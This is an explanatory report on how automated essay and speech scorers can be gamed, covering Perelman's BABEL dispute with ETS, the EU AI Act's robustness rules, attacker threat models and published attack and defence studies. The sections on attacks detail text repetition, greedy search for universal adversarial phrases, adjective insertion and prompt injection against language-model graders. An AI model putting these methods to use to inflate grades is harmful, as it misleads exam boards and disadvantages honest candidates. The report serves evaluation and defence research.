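Perelman answered in 2020 that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist. He had built BABEL to expose how e-rater grades, and nobody can run it in an exam room. But students can learn its methods by memorising rare words and padding their paragraphs, and he thinks the detector will almost certainly miss what they write. He also pointed out that, by ETS's own figures, even the newer e-rater gave a 5 to about three quarters of the nonsense written for the teachers' test and nearly all of the nonsense written for the summary task.

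Cahill and colleagues agree with Perelman that no candidate is likely to write like BABEL, and they say that nonsense mixed with reasonable text would be harder to detect. The two sides disagree about whether a mixed essay would still get an undeserved grade. ETS has some evidence that mild tampering achieves little. When Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer ones, 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this is only 10 words in a 200-word essay. In an email that ncarbone published in 2014, Perelman said he had gamed e-rater's online GRE test by scattering memorised words through an essay, but he gave no scores. Neither study covers the wide range between 5% tampering and pure nonsense, which includes anything a coached student might plausibly write.

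Classroom software is easier to experiment with than an exam. Measurement Incorporated, which sells a later version of Page's program to schools, posted a notice explaining what it means by a "good faith" essay. In an email published in *would you prefer to have your essay graded by a human* (Ravitch, 2015), Perelman takes the notice as a near-admission that pupils had been using BABEL or something similar. He is guessing at the company's motive, and Vantage Learning uses the same phrase simply to say what its scorer is for.

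### The dispute over access

The team also wanted to try a fifth scorer, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. Michael Winerip, a New York Times reporter, had asked for access on Perelman's behalf in 2012, but Peter Foltz, a Pearson vice president, refused because Perelman "wants to show why it doesn't work". LightSide's makers did give access, and Perelman has spoken of them with respect.

ETS had been more open than Pearson and let Perelman test e-rater. The New York Times reported his verdict, quoted by MIT News, that the system "can be easily gamed". He then made a milder proposal, to run student essays from the ASAP collection through Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, and compare its corrections with those of Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. ETS would agree only if it could review the findings and require him to correct anything it considered an error. If Perelman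 refused, he could still publish, but without naming ETS or its products.

Perelman called this censorship in the Washington Post. ETS denied the charge but did not dispute the terms. A company has a fair interest in correcting mistakes about its product before they are published, and Perelman had offered to show ETS the results and discuss them first. The ban on naming the scorer is harder to defend, because a test of an unnamed scorer is no use to the people whose essays that scorer grades.

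ncarbone, who admires Perelman's work, tried to see the matter from the companies' side. Perelman had made his aim clear, and he tested scorers with text that no student would write. Few people make things easy for someone they think is out to get them. ncarbone suggested that researchers follow Consumer Reports, a magazine that buys the products it tests and asks nobody's permission: professors could pay for Criterion and study it in their own classes. Perelman replied that he had raised this idea with ETS, and that ETS had told him its terms of use for classrooms bar published research without its permission. Only his account of that call is public.

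When outsiders can't test a scorer, most of the evidence comes from the people who sell it. When asked in 2016 for independent research on the scorer for a school exam it shared with other states, Maryland's education department pointed to three pages of references in a report by ETS and Pearson. Perelman (2016), in *Response to the letter from the Dr. Jack R. Smith*, counted 31 works in those references, 28 of which had lead authors who had worked for or advised ETS or Pearson. Those studies may all be correct, but nobody without a stake in the result had checked them as a buyer might expect.

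### Does secrecy protect a scorer?

Secrecy does make attacks harder. Without the published list of features, the BABEL team would have had to infer from returned scores that e-rater rewards long and rare words. This would have been slower, and on a test without a practice site they would have had to sit the exam many times. Secrecy about filters also delays attackers. PTE candidates eventually got round each update of Pearson's template detector, and a published list of known templates would have let them do it much sooner.

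Vendors have other reasons to keep their systems closed. They spend years collecting graded essays, which a competitor could use to build a rival product. The essays belong to candidates, some of them children, who did not write them for publication. A headline about computer-generated gibberish can also make people distrust a scorer that grades ordinary essays well.

Secrecy mainly hinders honest testers. A coaching company doesn't want to publish, so it doesn't need permission to. It can collect real scores from its clients and, in China, can have students practise on e-rater itself. An academic who agrees to ETS's terms may be unable to name the product. Cahill and colleagues write that developers "almost certainly will not think of everything" and rely to some extent on the writing community to find weaknesses. They also admit that it would be virtually impossible for anyone outside ETS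 to reproduce their exact results. It is a mistake to make outside testing so difficult if developers depend on it to find flaws.

Cryptographers have already settled a similar question. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The designer should assume that the method will eventually leak. The key is short enough to keep secret and easy to replace if it leaks.

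A scorer fits this only partly, because it has nothing that works like a key. Its weights reflect what human readers reward, so anyone who trains on similar essays will get a similar scorer, and a vendor that changed the weights at random would produce worse grades. The essay question in an exam does work like a key. Examiners can draw it from a large pool and retire it after use, and a leaked question spoils only one sitting. But keeping the question secret doesn't protect against a universal attack.

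The other difference is that good ciphers stay secure after publication, which nobody has shown for an essay scorer. Publishing a scorer's weights would probably make cheating easier. So Kerckhoffs's principle is a poor argument for publishing everything, but a good standard for testing. A vendor should test its scorer against attackers who know the features and have seen many scores, since real attackers often do. It can also give outside testers access under an agreement that protects candidates' essays and delays publication of the findings until a fix is ready, as is normal in software security.

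### Who can demand a test?

The people who can require tests of a closed scoring system are, at present, mostly its customers. An education department can write testing into its contract, and two groups of US states that shared exams asked their vendors for studies of whether the machine grades were reliable. But when parent groups wrote to state education commissioners in April 2016 to ask for the studies, only five officials had replied after a month, according to Network for Public Education. Pearson posted a 2014 study after the letter and a reporter's enquiry, but it did not mention gaming. The other study, from the testing company AIR, found that the best gaming strategies had significantly raised the scores of weak answers. It also found that repeated text did not fool one program, and Network for Public Education objects that the study generalised from this to all scorers.

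The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate learning outcomes or determine admission to education (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026), and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring as an example. An essay scorer for schools or university entrance would normally count as high-risk. It is less clear whether scorers for language tests taken for a visa or a job would count. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for such borderline cases until July 2026, according to *EU AI Act*, an article on an e-assessment website.

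Under the robustness duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act (official text, European Commission, *Article 15*), a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An essay written to inflate its own grade fits that definition well. Whether the candidate is an unauthorised third party is debatable, since the exam board invited the candidate to submit an essay. The article also leaves open how much robustness is "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

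None of this applies yet. The duties for education systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July with an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027. National regulators have had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but they can't enforce these duties until December 2027. They will then be able to demand a provider's documentation and training data and, as a last resort, its source code, but candidates and independent researchers get no right to test a scorer.

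Scorers already in use may stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market before December 2027 comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule. Vendors sometimes refit their scorers, as in Texas in spring 2024. If regulators treat refitting as routine maintenance, the provider of a private language test could keep using an old scorer for years without having to meet Article 15.

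## What does a black-box attacker want, and what limits the attempt?

How robust a scorer needs to be depends on which attackers it has to withstand. A pupil who pads an essay with adverbs is a much smaller problem than a coaching firm with thousands of past scores. Security researchers describe an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and limits in a threat model. Without one, a vendor's claim that its scorer is robust means little, because readers can't tell which attackers the scorer is supposed to withstand.

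### The goal and its limits

Let x be the essay a writer would honestly have submitted, and x′ the altered version. The target scorer gives an essay the grade f, and a careful human reader would give it the grade h. The attacker tries to

maximise f(x′) − f(x)

under these conditions:

- h(x′) ≤ h(x), so a human would not rate the altered essay higher
- x′ passes the filters that set unusual essays aside
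- the attacker submits at most Q essays to the target (the query budget)

The honest essay is fixed, so subtracting its score, f(x), does not change which alteration is best. The subtraction matters when measuring the attack, because a scorer may overrate a weak essay that nobody has altered. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, also define success as a gain in score. They criticise an earlier study, *GradingAttack* (2026), for measuring how far an attack reduced the scorer's accuracy. An attack that lowered a deserved 5 to a 2 would do well on that measure, even though students want higher scores.

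Without the limit on the human grade, ordinary revision would count as an attack. A student who replaced a muddled paragraph with a good one would raise f, and the best possible x′ would be an excellent essay. But the limit also excludes some real attacks. A memorised PTE template can read well, so a person who doesn't recognise it may rate the essay above anything the candidate could have written alone, and the template then doesn't count as an attack. One remedy is to let h be the grade of a reader who knows which parts the candidate memorised. Another is to subtract any rise in the human grade from the rise in the machine's grade. If the machine's grade rises by 2 points and the human's by 0.5, 1.5 points are undeserved.

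In image recognition, researchers usually require the altered picture to look almost the same as the original. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) applies this to text by requiring the difference between the original x and the altered x′, measured by a proxy for human perception, to stay below a small number ε. An attack on an essay scorer doesn't need this limit because the examiner never sees x, so x′ can be a completely different essay as long as it is no better than x.

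The essay must also get past the filters, because a high machine grade is useless if it never counts. E-rater gave BABEL's 1,071-word essay a 0 for its length alone, and most testing programs send flagged essays to a person. On the GRE, analysts also check every essay with software that detects similar text, according to ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*. This is a particular problem for anyone who sells passages to memorise, because a passage becomes easier to detect as more candidates use it.

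The query budget matters because an attacker with unlimited queries could try every word in the dictionary. Score It Now, the practice site the BABEL team used, charged $20 to score two essays, according to PowerScore, a test-preparation company. At that price, the 39 scores Perelman described would have cost about $400, which a small team can afford. Scoring a single essay 20,000 times, with a different word added each time, would have cost $200,000.

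Cleverer methods need fewer queries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a figure of typically under 1,000 for recent methods. That would cost up to $10,000 at Score It Now's price, too much for most students but not for a company. However, many of these methods come from image recognition, where an attacker can make each pixel very slightly darker. Vassilev and colleagues point out that text doesn't allow such gradual changes, so the figure may not apply to essays. Raina and colleagues note that sending many queries may also arouse suspicion.

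### Four attackers and what they find out

| Attacker | Essays they can submit to the target | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Exam candidate | One per sitting | Nothing before the exam, a rounded total afterwards |
| Student with a practice tool | Dozens, if the tool is cheap | A total, often with scores or comments on separate traits |
| Coaching firm | One per client, so hundreds or thousands | Rounded totals from different writers on different questions |
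| Researcher | Unlimited on their own scorer, few or none on a closed one | Unrounded scores and the internals of their own scorer |

Rounded scores can hide small improvements from an attacker. Suppose a change lifts the scorer's internal result from 3.1 to 3.4. An attacker who sees those figures keeps the change and looks for another. If the system reports only a rounded 3 both times, the attacker will probably discard the change, although two such changes together would have produced a 4. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish score-based attacks, which use a model's confidence scores or other raw outputs, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final answer.

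The exam candidate gets the least information. The GRE reports one writing score, which ETS has based on a single 30-minute essay since September 2023. Before that, candidates wrote two essays, and PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* explains that ETS averaged their grades and reported the result in half-point steps. A trick that worked on only one essay would have had only half the effect on the average. With a single essay, a trick is no longer diluted this way, but if the reported score combines a human grade with a machine grade, candidates still can't tell which grade a trick changed.

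A practice tool can also reveal what the scorer ignores. PowerScore's reviewer paid for Score It Now and got comments on grammar, mechanics, usage, style, organisation and development, but the tool did not evaluate the essay's content. A student could reasonably conclude that checking facts was a waste of time, at least where no human would read the essay. Relying on this is risky because the exam may use a different version of the scorer or add filters that the practice tool lacks.

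A coaching firm has plenty of results, but they are hard to compare because each comes from a different writer. Suppose a memorised phrase is worth half a point, and clients' scores have a standard deviation of one point (both figures are invented). With five clients who use the phrase and five who don't, the two groups would typically differ by about 0.6 points by chance alone, enough to hide the effect. With 100 in each group, the chance difference would be about 0.14 points, and the effect would be easy to detect. The comparison would still be biased if weaker clients used the phrase more, which the firm could prevent by assigning it at random. The PTE influencers who noticed that "the algorithm had changed" probably did something similar informally by watching their followers' scores fall.

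Researchers can submit both x and x′ and pay people to grade both, which the other attackers normally cannot do. This lets them check the limit on the human grade as well as the gain. They aim to measure how much a trick gains on average over many essays, rather than to raise one particular grade. However, the scorer they can study this thoroughly is usually one they built themselves.

### Why a candidate with one submission needs a universal attack

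Even after the exam, a candidate can't tell whether a trick worked. To learn that x′ scores higher than x, someone has to submit both for the same question, and a candidate submits only one. Sitting the exam again doesn't help, because the question will usually be different.

All the experimenting therefore has to happen beforehand, on other essays, and the result has to work on a question the candidate has not seen. A universal attack meets both requirements. If δ is a passage that can be added to any essay, the attacker looks for the δ that

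maximises the average of f(x + δ) − f(x) over many essays and questions

where the plus sign means that the texts are joined. The same formula covers a rule, such as "replace short words with long ones", if x + δ is taken to mean the essay after the writer has applied the rule.

A universal attack can't beat the best alteration for a particular essay, because the attacker could have chosen the universal one for that essay too. The candidate accepts a smaller gain in return for an attack that can be prepared before the exam. It must also be easy to remember. GRE candidates type in a basic word processor with no spelling or grammar checker, so a long string of odd words would be difficult to reproduce, but people often memorise paragraphs of ordinary academic prose for exams.

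Coaching firms also need a reusable trick, though for a different reason. They can't write a new one for every client and question. Raina and colleagues note more generally that working out a separate attack for each response is impractical.

### Three published threat models

Three studies state their assumptions in enough detail to compare. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) assume a classroom setting in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. Li and colleagues assume a student who submits once, for homework or in an exam, and Raina and colleagues consider anyone whose text a language model will grade.

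| | Silveira and colleagues | Raina and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Portuguese essays in the format of Brazil's university entrance exam | Machine-written summaries and dialogue replies | Student answers in four subjects, one of them essay writing |
| Knowledge of the target | None | Possibly none, and no access to its weights | None of the model, rubric or instructions |
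| Submissions to the target | Repeated, and students share tips | Limited by cost or suspicion | One |
| Feedback from the target | Final score | None needed | Final score |
| Stand-in used to prepare the attack | A linear model with 72 text features | A smaller language model, open to full inspection | For one of three methods, a language-model grader and practice questions |
| Alteration | Padding, repetition or a made-up essay | A short phrase at the end | A string added to an unchanged answer |
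| Limit on what a human would notice | None stated | A small change, by a stand-in for human perception | None stated |
| Filters | None | A check for improbable text, as a possible defence | Programs that screen answers, as a possible defence |

Each study departs from its threat model. Silveira and colleagues describe students who learn from the scores they get back, but don't simulate those queries. Instead, they fit the linear model to the human grades in their dataset and assume students would come to believe that the features with the largest weights matter most. Real students would see the target's behaviour, including any quirks the human graders did not share, but they would have far fewer essays to learn from and no software to measure 72 features.

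The study also assumes that students won't put much effort into cheating. It rules out an attack that tries combinations of the scorer's whole vocabulary, because with Gemini, one of the scorers in the study, that would take at least 256,000 attempts. The assumption seems reasonable for a classroom, though a coaching firm with money at stake might try harder. A case in NIST's guide suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation.

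Li and colleagues assume a student who submits only once, but one of their methods refines the added string over many rounds, using the score from each round. They run these rounds on practice questions that don't appear in the final test. Gemini-3-Flash provides the practice scores and is also one of the five models they later attack, so for that target the student has in effect practiced on the same model that grades the exam. Only the other four targets test whether the string works on a model it wasn't developed on.

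In practice, Raina and colleagues limit how noticeable the attack is to humans by keeping the phrase short compared with the text. But even four unrelated words at the end of an essay would puzzle any reader, while a long memorised introduction might not.

### Where these attacks fit in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative ones, which produce text or images.

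A scorer built from features or a trained neural network is predictive. Fooling it after training with an altered essay is evasion. NIST counts this as an integrity violation, meaning the attacker makes the system produce the output they want instead of the right one. The evasion is black-box if the attacker can only submit essays and read the scores, as in Silveira and colleagues' attacks on their trained scorers. Raina and colleagues first run a white-box attack on a surrogate, then reuse the resulting phrase against other models, which NIST treats under transferability.

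Li and colleagues' attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will process. NIST calls it direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party plants the instructions in material the system will read. A student using a practice tool is the main user, so the injection is direct. In an exam, the board runs the model and the student only supplies a document, so "indirect" is the better description. That term also fits who is harmed, since Vassilev and colleagues note that indirect injection often harms the main user, here the exam board.

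The guide also has a gray-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as which features a system measures. By that standard, someone who has read ETS's list of e-rater's features is a gray-box attacker, even without the weights or code. The BABEL team would also fall into this category.

Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, is a less likely threat. Texas refits its models on answers from the live exam, so a gamed essay could end up in the training data. But human readers supply the grades used for training, and a low human grade on a gamed essay would push the model towards giving lower scores to essays that use the same trick.

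### How a human reader changes the gain

The formal goal concerns the machine's grade, but the candidate wants a higher final grade. How much the machine's grade affects the final grade depends on how the exam combines machine and human grading.

Suppose a person gives an essay a 3, and the machine would also have given the honest version a 3. The exam averages the two grades unless they differ by more than one point, in which case a second person's grade replaces the machine's. If a trick raises the machine's grade to 4, the final grade is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. If it raises the machine's grade to 5, a second person grades the essay. If that person also gives it a 3, the final grade is 3, the same as without the trick.

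The table compares this rule with grading by machine alone and with a design in which the machine only checks the human's score. Every human reader in the table gives the essay a 3.

| Machine grade | Machine alone | Averaged with a human | Machine only checks the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Under the averaging rule, the machine can raise the final grade to at most half a point above the human grade. A trick can gain at most one point. This happens when the human gives a 3 and the trick raises the machine grade from 2 to 4, which moves the average from 2.5 to 3.5. The trick must also not annoy the human reader. If clumsy padding lowers the human grade from 3 to 2 while raising the machine grade to 4, a second person grades the essay, probably also gives it a 2, and the candidate loses a full point.

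The GMAT, a business-school admissions test, averaged IntelliMetric's grade with a human's before it dropped its essay, and called in another reader if the two differed by more than one point, according to Experts' Global, a GMAT preparation company. For the GRE, PrepScholar says only that the two grades must "closely agree". An attacker who doesn't know the largest allowed difference can't tell how much they can safely inflate the machine's grade, and would also have to guess the human's grade.

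When the machine is only a check, its grade doesn't count toward the average. The GRE's older rule worked this way, and in 2015 PowerScore gave the rule's threshold as half a point.

Inflating the machine grade could still help a candidate whose first reader is lenient. Suppose that reader gives a 4 to an essay that most readers would give a 3. An accurate machine grade of 3 would bring in a second reader, whose 3 would be averaged with the 4 to give a final grade of 3.5. An inflated machine grade of 4 would agree with the first reader, and the 4 would stand. The candidate would gain half a point, but only because the first reader had graded the essay too high.

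A candidate keeps the whole gain when the machine grades alone, and random human checks reduce it only slightly. *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (Ravipati, 2016) reports that PARCC, a group of US states that shared a school exam, planned in 2016 to have machines score about two thirds of essays and to give a random 10% of all responses a second score. If a person's grade replaced the machine's in those cases, as it does in Texas, a candidate who gained two points by tricking the machine would keep them nine times in ten, for an average gain of 1.8 points. Sending suspicious essays to a person works better, as long as the filters can detect the trick.

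According to Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, people review only some TOEFL responses, and the proportion is not public. Neither candidates nor the universities that rely on the scores can therefore work out how much of an inflated machine grade would remain after human review.

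## How far can someone get by changing essays and watching the score?

The simplest black-box test is to alter essays in the same way and compare their scores before and after. The average difference over thousands of essays shows whether the alteration raises scores enough to be worth a candidate's effort.

### Pasting the essay in twice

Ravindran and Choi (2025), two ETS researchers, ran this kind of test on a modern neural scorer in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model that anyone can download, on 15,528 essays from PERSUADE 2.0. On another 10,356 essays from the collection, its grades agreed with the human ones at a QWK of 0.87. The researchers then altered every test essay in seven ways and scored each version.

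| Alteration | Average change on a scale of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Whole essay appears twice | +0.93 |
| Whole essay appears three times | +1.28 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays at the end | −0.09 |
| Words typical of low-scoring essays at the end | −0.13 |
| An ornate paragraph that fits no topic at the end | −0.05 |
| Blocks of text in random order | −0.06 |
| All words in random order | −2.10 |

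Repeating an essay's text was the only change that raised scores. After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point. Of the tripled ones, about 50% gained one point and 40% gained two. Very few essays lost points. Middling essays gained the most. When tripled, those that humans had graded 3 rose by an average of 1.49 points, while those already at 6, the top score, could not rise.

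Repeating text probably raises scores because longer essays tend to get higher grades. A network trained on honest essays has little chance to learn that the second half of an essay might repeat the first. Crude repetition also worked best on e-rater in 2001, and a much more accurate kind of scorer had the same weakness 24 years later.

Ravindran and Choi suggest that the added words and the ornate paragraph failed because the network takes context into account and discounts vocabulary that doesn't belong. That may be right, but the additions were tiny, and the researchers tried only one ornate paragraph, of 26 words. A PTE template supplies a large part of an essay and fits the question at least loosely, so templates could still work on such a scorer.

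Putting the blocks of an essay out of order hardly changes its score, so a candidate who inserts memorised paragraphs may not need to worry much about where they go.

Ravindran and Choi call their study preliminary, and they tested only one model, which they built for research. Nobody regraded the altered essays, but any reader would immediately notice a pasted copy, so the trick could work only where a machine grades alone and has no check for repetition.

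### Overstable and oversensitive scorers

Older studies of now-outdated scorers named two opposite faults. A scorer is overstable if large changes to an essay barely move its score, and oversensitive if small changes move it a lot. Oversensitivity is more useful to a cheat, because overstability lets someone ruin an essay without losing marks but doesn't raise the grade. Overstability helps mainly when a candidate wants to pad an essay, since filler can add length without lowering the score.

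*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) presents 15 tests that work on any scorer. Some add text to an essay, such as song lyrics, extracts from speeches, Wikipedia sentences or plain falsehoods. Others delete the opening, the ending or random lines, spoil the grammar, swap in poor synonyms or shuffle the sentences. The last test replaces the whole essay with BABEL's output. The researchers applied the tests to 2,600 answers from the ASAP collection, with most tests changing up to 25% of an answer, and scored the altered answers with five programs: edX's feature-based EASE and four neural networks.

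The five scorers responded very differently to altered essays. EASE raised the score of about four in five, though usually not by much. One network, which stores sample answers for each grade and compares new essays with them, changed scores by a lot but in no consistent direction. When the researchers added text, it raised about half of the scores and lowered the rest, while the best of the five, an older type of network called an LSTM, lowered more than 90%. Kabra and colleagues conclude that essay scorers are highly overstable, which is hard to reconcile with the LSTM's result.

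They also write that almost all the models gave BABEL's gibberish at least 60% of the marks, but this is true of only three of the five. The other two stayed below 60% of the maximum on every question. On a question graded from 1 to 6, the five scores were 5.6, 4.4, 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0.

For comparison, 200 people graded some of the altered essays. Depending on the alteration, 69% to 92% of them gave the altered version a lower grade than the original. They were most lenient about repeated sentences, cutting the grade by about 16% on average. Some of them saw the original essay's grade first, which may have prompted them to mark the altered version down.

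Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause inside three neural scorers, one of them built on BERT, a language model from 2018. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used gradients to split each essay's score into contributions from its individual words. A minority of the words accounted for most of the score, regardless of the words around them. When the researchers deleted the quarter of the words that contributed least, the BERT scorer kept about 95% of its agreement with human graders. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 2% to 10%, up about as often as down, and shuffling the words had a similar effect. Singla and colleagues concluded that the scorers treated an essay as a bag of words, ignoring their order.

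Scorers seem to have become better at penalizing scrambled words, since DeBERTa gave essays with scrambled words more than two points less. The comparison with earlier scorers is loose because the essays came from different collections.

The three older scorers were oversensitive as well. Adding three well-chosen words raised the scores of 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the scorer and the question. In one case, the same three-word phrase raised the score of every essay on a question, by an average of half the scale. Rare words did not generally help, and unlike e-rater, these scorers gave lower scores for several of the words BABEL uses often.

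Singla and colleagues needed a white-box attack to find the three-word phrases, but they compare the phrases to cheat codes that every candidate could then use.

### Nonsense and padding in short answers

Some scorers grade short factual answers for content, not style. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, tested how much content these scorers require. They generated 25,000 worthless answers and submitted them to scorers for ten school questions in science and English. Some answers were random letters or random words. Others were lists of nouns, fragments of real answers, or correct answers with the words shuffled.

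On average, an older type of scorer that looks for particular words and letter sequences gave zero to about 77% of the worthless answers, while a neural scorer gave zero to only 53%. Yet the neural scorer was better on real answers, with a QWK of 0.77 against 0.67.

Some failures were much worse than the averages suggest. On one chemistry question, the older scorer gave credit to more than 90% of answers made of random letters. It had learned to associate certain letter pairs, such as "kg", with correct answers, and random strings contain such pairs by chance.

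Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, repeated the exercise in English, German, French and Spanish with a scorer of the older type. Results again depended heavily on the question and the training sample. One version, trained on students' answers to a physics question, matched human grades with a QWK of 0.65 but rejected less than a fifth of the answers made of unrelated words. Another, trained on paid online workers' answers to a chemistry question, rejected all of them but reached a QWK of only 0.15, so a school choosing between the two by QWK would have picked the one that accepted most of the nonsense answers.

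Students are unlikely to type random letters in an exam. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also tried a subtler trick from an earlier study, inserting common adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers. The researchers who devised it assumed that students could learn from practice questions only whether an answer was accepted. They took 100 frequent adjectives and 100 frequent adverbs from a general collection of English texts, placed them before the nouns and verbs in wrong answers, and recorded which insertions got an answer accepted. Most of the successful words were either more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones in the training sample, or almost absent from the sample.

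Inserting adjectives lowered the accuracy of two neural models by 8 to 22 percentage points (10 to 22 in the study's abstract) across short-answer grading and three related language tasks. A student would probably achieve less, because the researchers tried many insertions on each answer and a student in an exam gets only one attempt. Misplaced adjectives could also lower an essay's score, since style counts in essays.

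Seven experienced graders then rated 30 answers for how natural, correct and suspicious they seemed. Four graders read the originals and three read the altered versions. Graders rated the altered answers as less natural, but no more correct and not significantly more suspicious. They wanted to act on a suspicion of cheating after 14 of 120 readings of the originals and 5 of 90 readings of the altered versions. The study could have missed a small rise in suspicion because it had so few graders and they rarely agreed on what looked suspicious. Graders who read the originals tended to suspect answers that were wrong or badly written, which is a risk to honest students.

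Length matters for short answers too. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which repeating a wrong answer once or twice could get a neural scorer to accept it.

### One phrase for every speaker

An attacker who watches the score can raise it further than one who follows a fixed rule, by keeping each change that helps and building on it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) used this method on a scorer they had built for Linguaskill Business, an English speaking test. In one section, candidates talk about a topic for up to a minute. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a neural network grades the text from 0 to 6.

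The researchers wanted a single phrase that would raise any candidate's score, and they searched for it without using the network's internals:

1. They used a simpler scorer to pick the 100 most promising words from the recogniser's vocabulary.
2. They added each of these words in turn to the end of answers from 200 speakers, and kept the one that gave the highest average score.
3. With that word in place, they searched for the next one in the same way, and so on.

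Adding a six-word phrase to answers from 202 other speakers raised the average score from 3.49 to 4.33. A 20-word phrase raised it to about 5.7, close to the maximum, although the answers averaged only 79 words. Random phrases had no effect. The six-word phrase still worked at the beginning of an answer (average 4.08) or in the middle (4.13). On other types of question, the phrases raised scores by about half as much.

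The phrase would be easy to memorise, but the researchers added it to the transcripts rather than having anyone say it aloud. Their speech recogniser made errors on about one word in five, so a spoken phrase might not reach the scorer intact. They also did not ask human examiners how they would judge a candidate who ended every answer with the same six unconnected words.

### What the defences achieve

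The obvious defence against an essay that repeats its own text is to check for repetition. Ravindran and Choi expect simple preprocessing to catch such essays, though they did not test this. A program could compare each sentence with all the others and flag exact matches. But a cheat can reword the copy, as some writers did with e-rater. The check must therefore allow for small differences, and it may then flag essays by honest writers who restate a point. A length limit alone is weaker, because a 250-word essay pasted in twice is still only 500 words long.

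Another approach is to look for text that differs from normal student writing. Singla and colleagues built a detector that flags essays with abnormal perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity is high when words are hard to predict from the ones before them. On three ASAP questions, the detector caught all the BABEL essays, at least 98% of the shuffled ones and 80% to 83% of those with words swapped for synonyms. It passed about 99% of normal essays.

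Their second detector looks for words that contribute an unusually large share of the score, as the three-word phrases did. It needs the scorer's gradients, which a vendor has. It was right 94.3% of the time, but half of the essays in the test contained an attack, and in a real exam very few would. On one question it caught 99% of the attacks and 84% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 19% of the honest essays. At those rates, if 100 essays in 10,000 contained such a phrase, the detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag nearly 1,900 honest essays.

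Singla and colleagues also ran a small pilot at a large language-testing company, where 3 experts and 20 candidates tried to fool the live scorer. The detectors caught most of the repetition, gibberish, invented words and inserted phrases, with an average F1 of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1). For bad grammar and partial copying of the question, the average was only 0.48. Honest candidates also make grammatical errors, and many start by restating the question, so the company can't simply reject such answers.

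Filters for short answers also reject real student work. Ding and colleagues tried flagging answers in which too many words were missing from a dictionary. This blocked much of the nonsense but also 3.6% of real student answers. A stricter filter, which in effect rejected any answer containing a word absent from the training sample, blocked more nonsense but also more than half of the real answers.

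For the speaking test, Raina, Gales and Knill compared four ways of detecting their six-word phrase. The best method graded each answer with a second, feature-based scorer and looked for a gap between the two scores. The phrase raised the second scorer's average only slightly, from 3.88 to 4.02. This method reached an F0.5 of 0.8, a measure like F1 that gives precision more weight. A check for off-topic answers did worst, because nearly all of each answer was still on topic.

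An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a phrase that avoids it. The researchers found one that kept the gap between the two scorers below the detection threshold and still raised the average score to 4.15. The defence cut the gain from 0.84 points to 0.66.

A vendor can also send answers to a person when the scorer's confidence is low, as Texas and TOEFL already do. This should help against attacks that insert adjectives and adverbs. Before the attack, the scorer typically gave the vulnerable answers a 45% to 65% probability of being wrong, compared with 80% to 100% for most wrong answers. After the attack, it accepted them with similarly low confidence.

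### Training on altered essays

Developers can also add altered essays to the training sample, with the grades they deserve, so that the scorer learns to mark such essays down. Ding and colleagues found this the most promising defence for their older scorer. After training on shuffled answers, the scorer rejected most of the nonsense, with the smallest loss of accuracy on real answers. Kabra and colleagues trained on five kinds of altered essay, lowering each target grade by as much as human raters had, but the scores improved only marginally.

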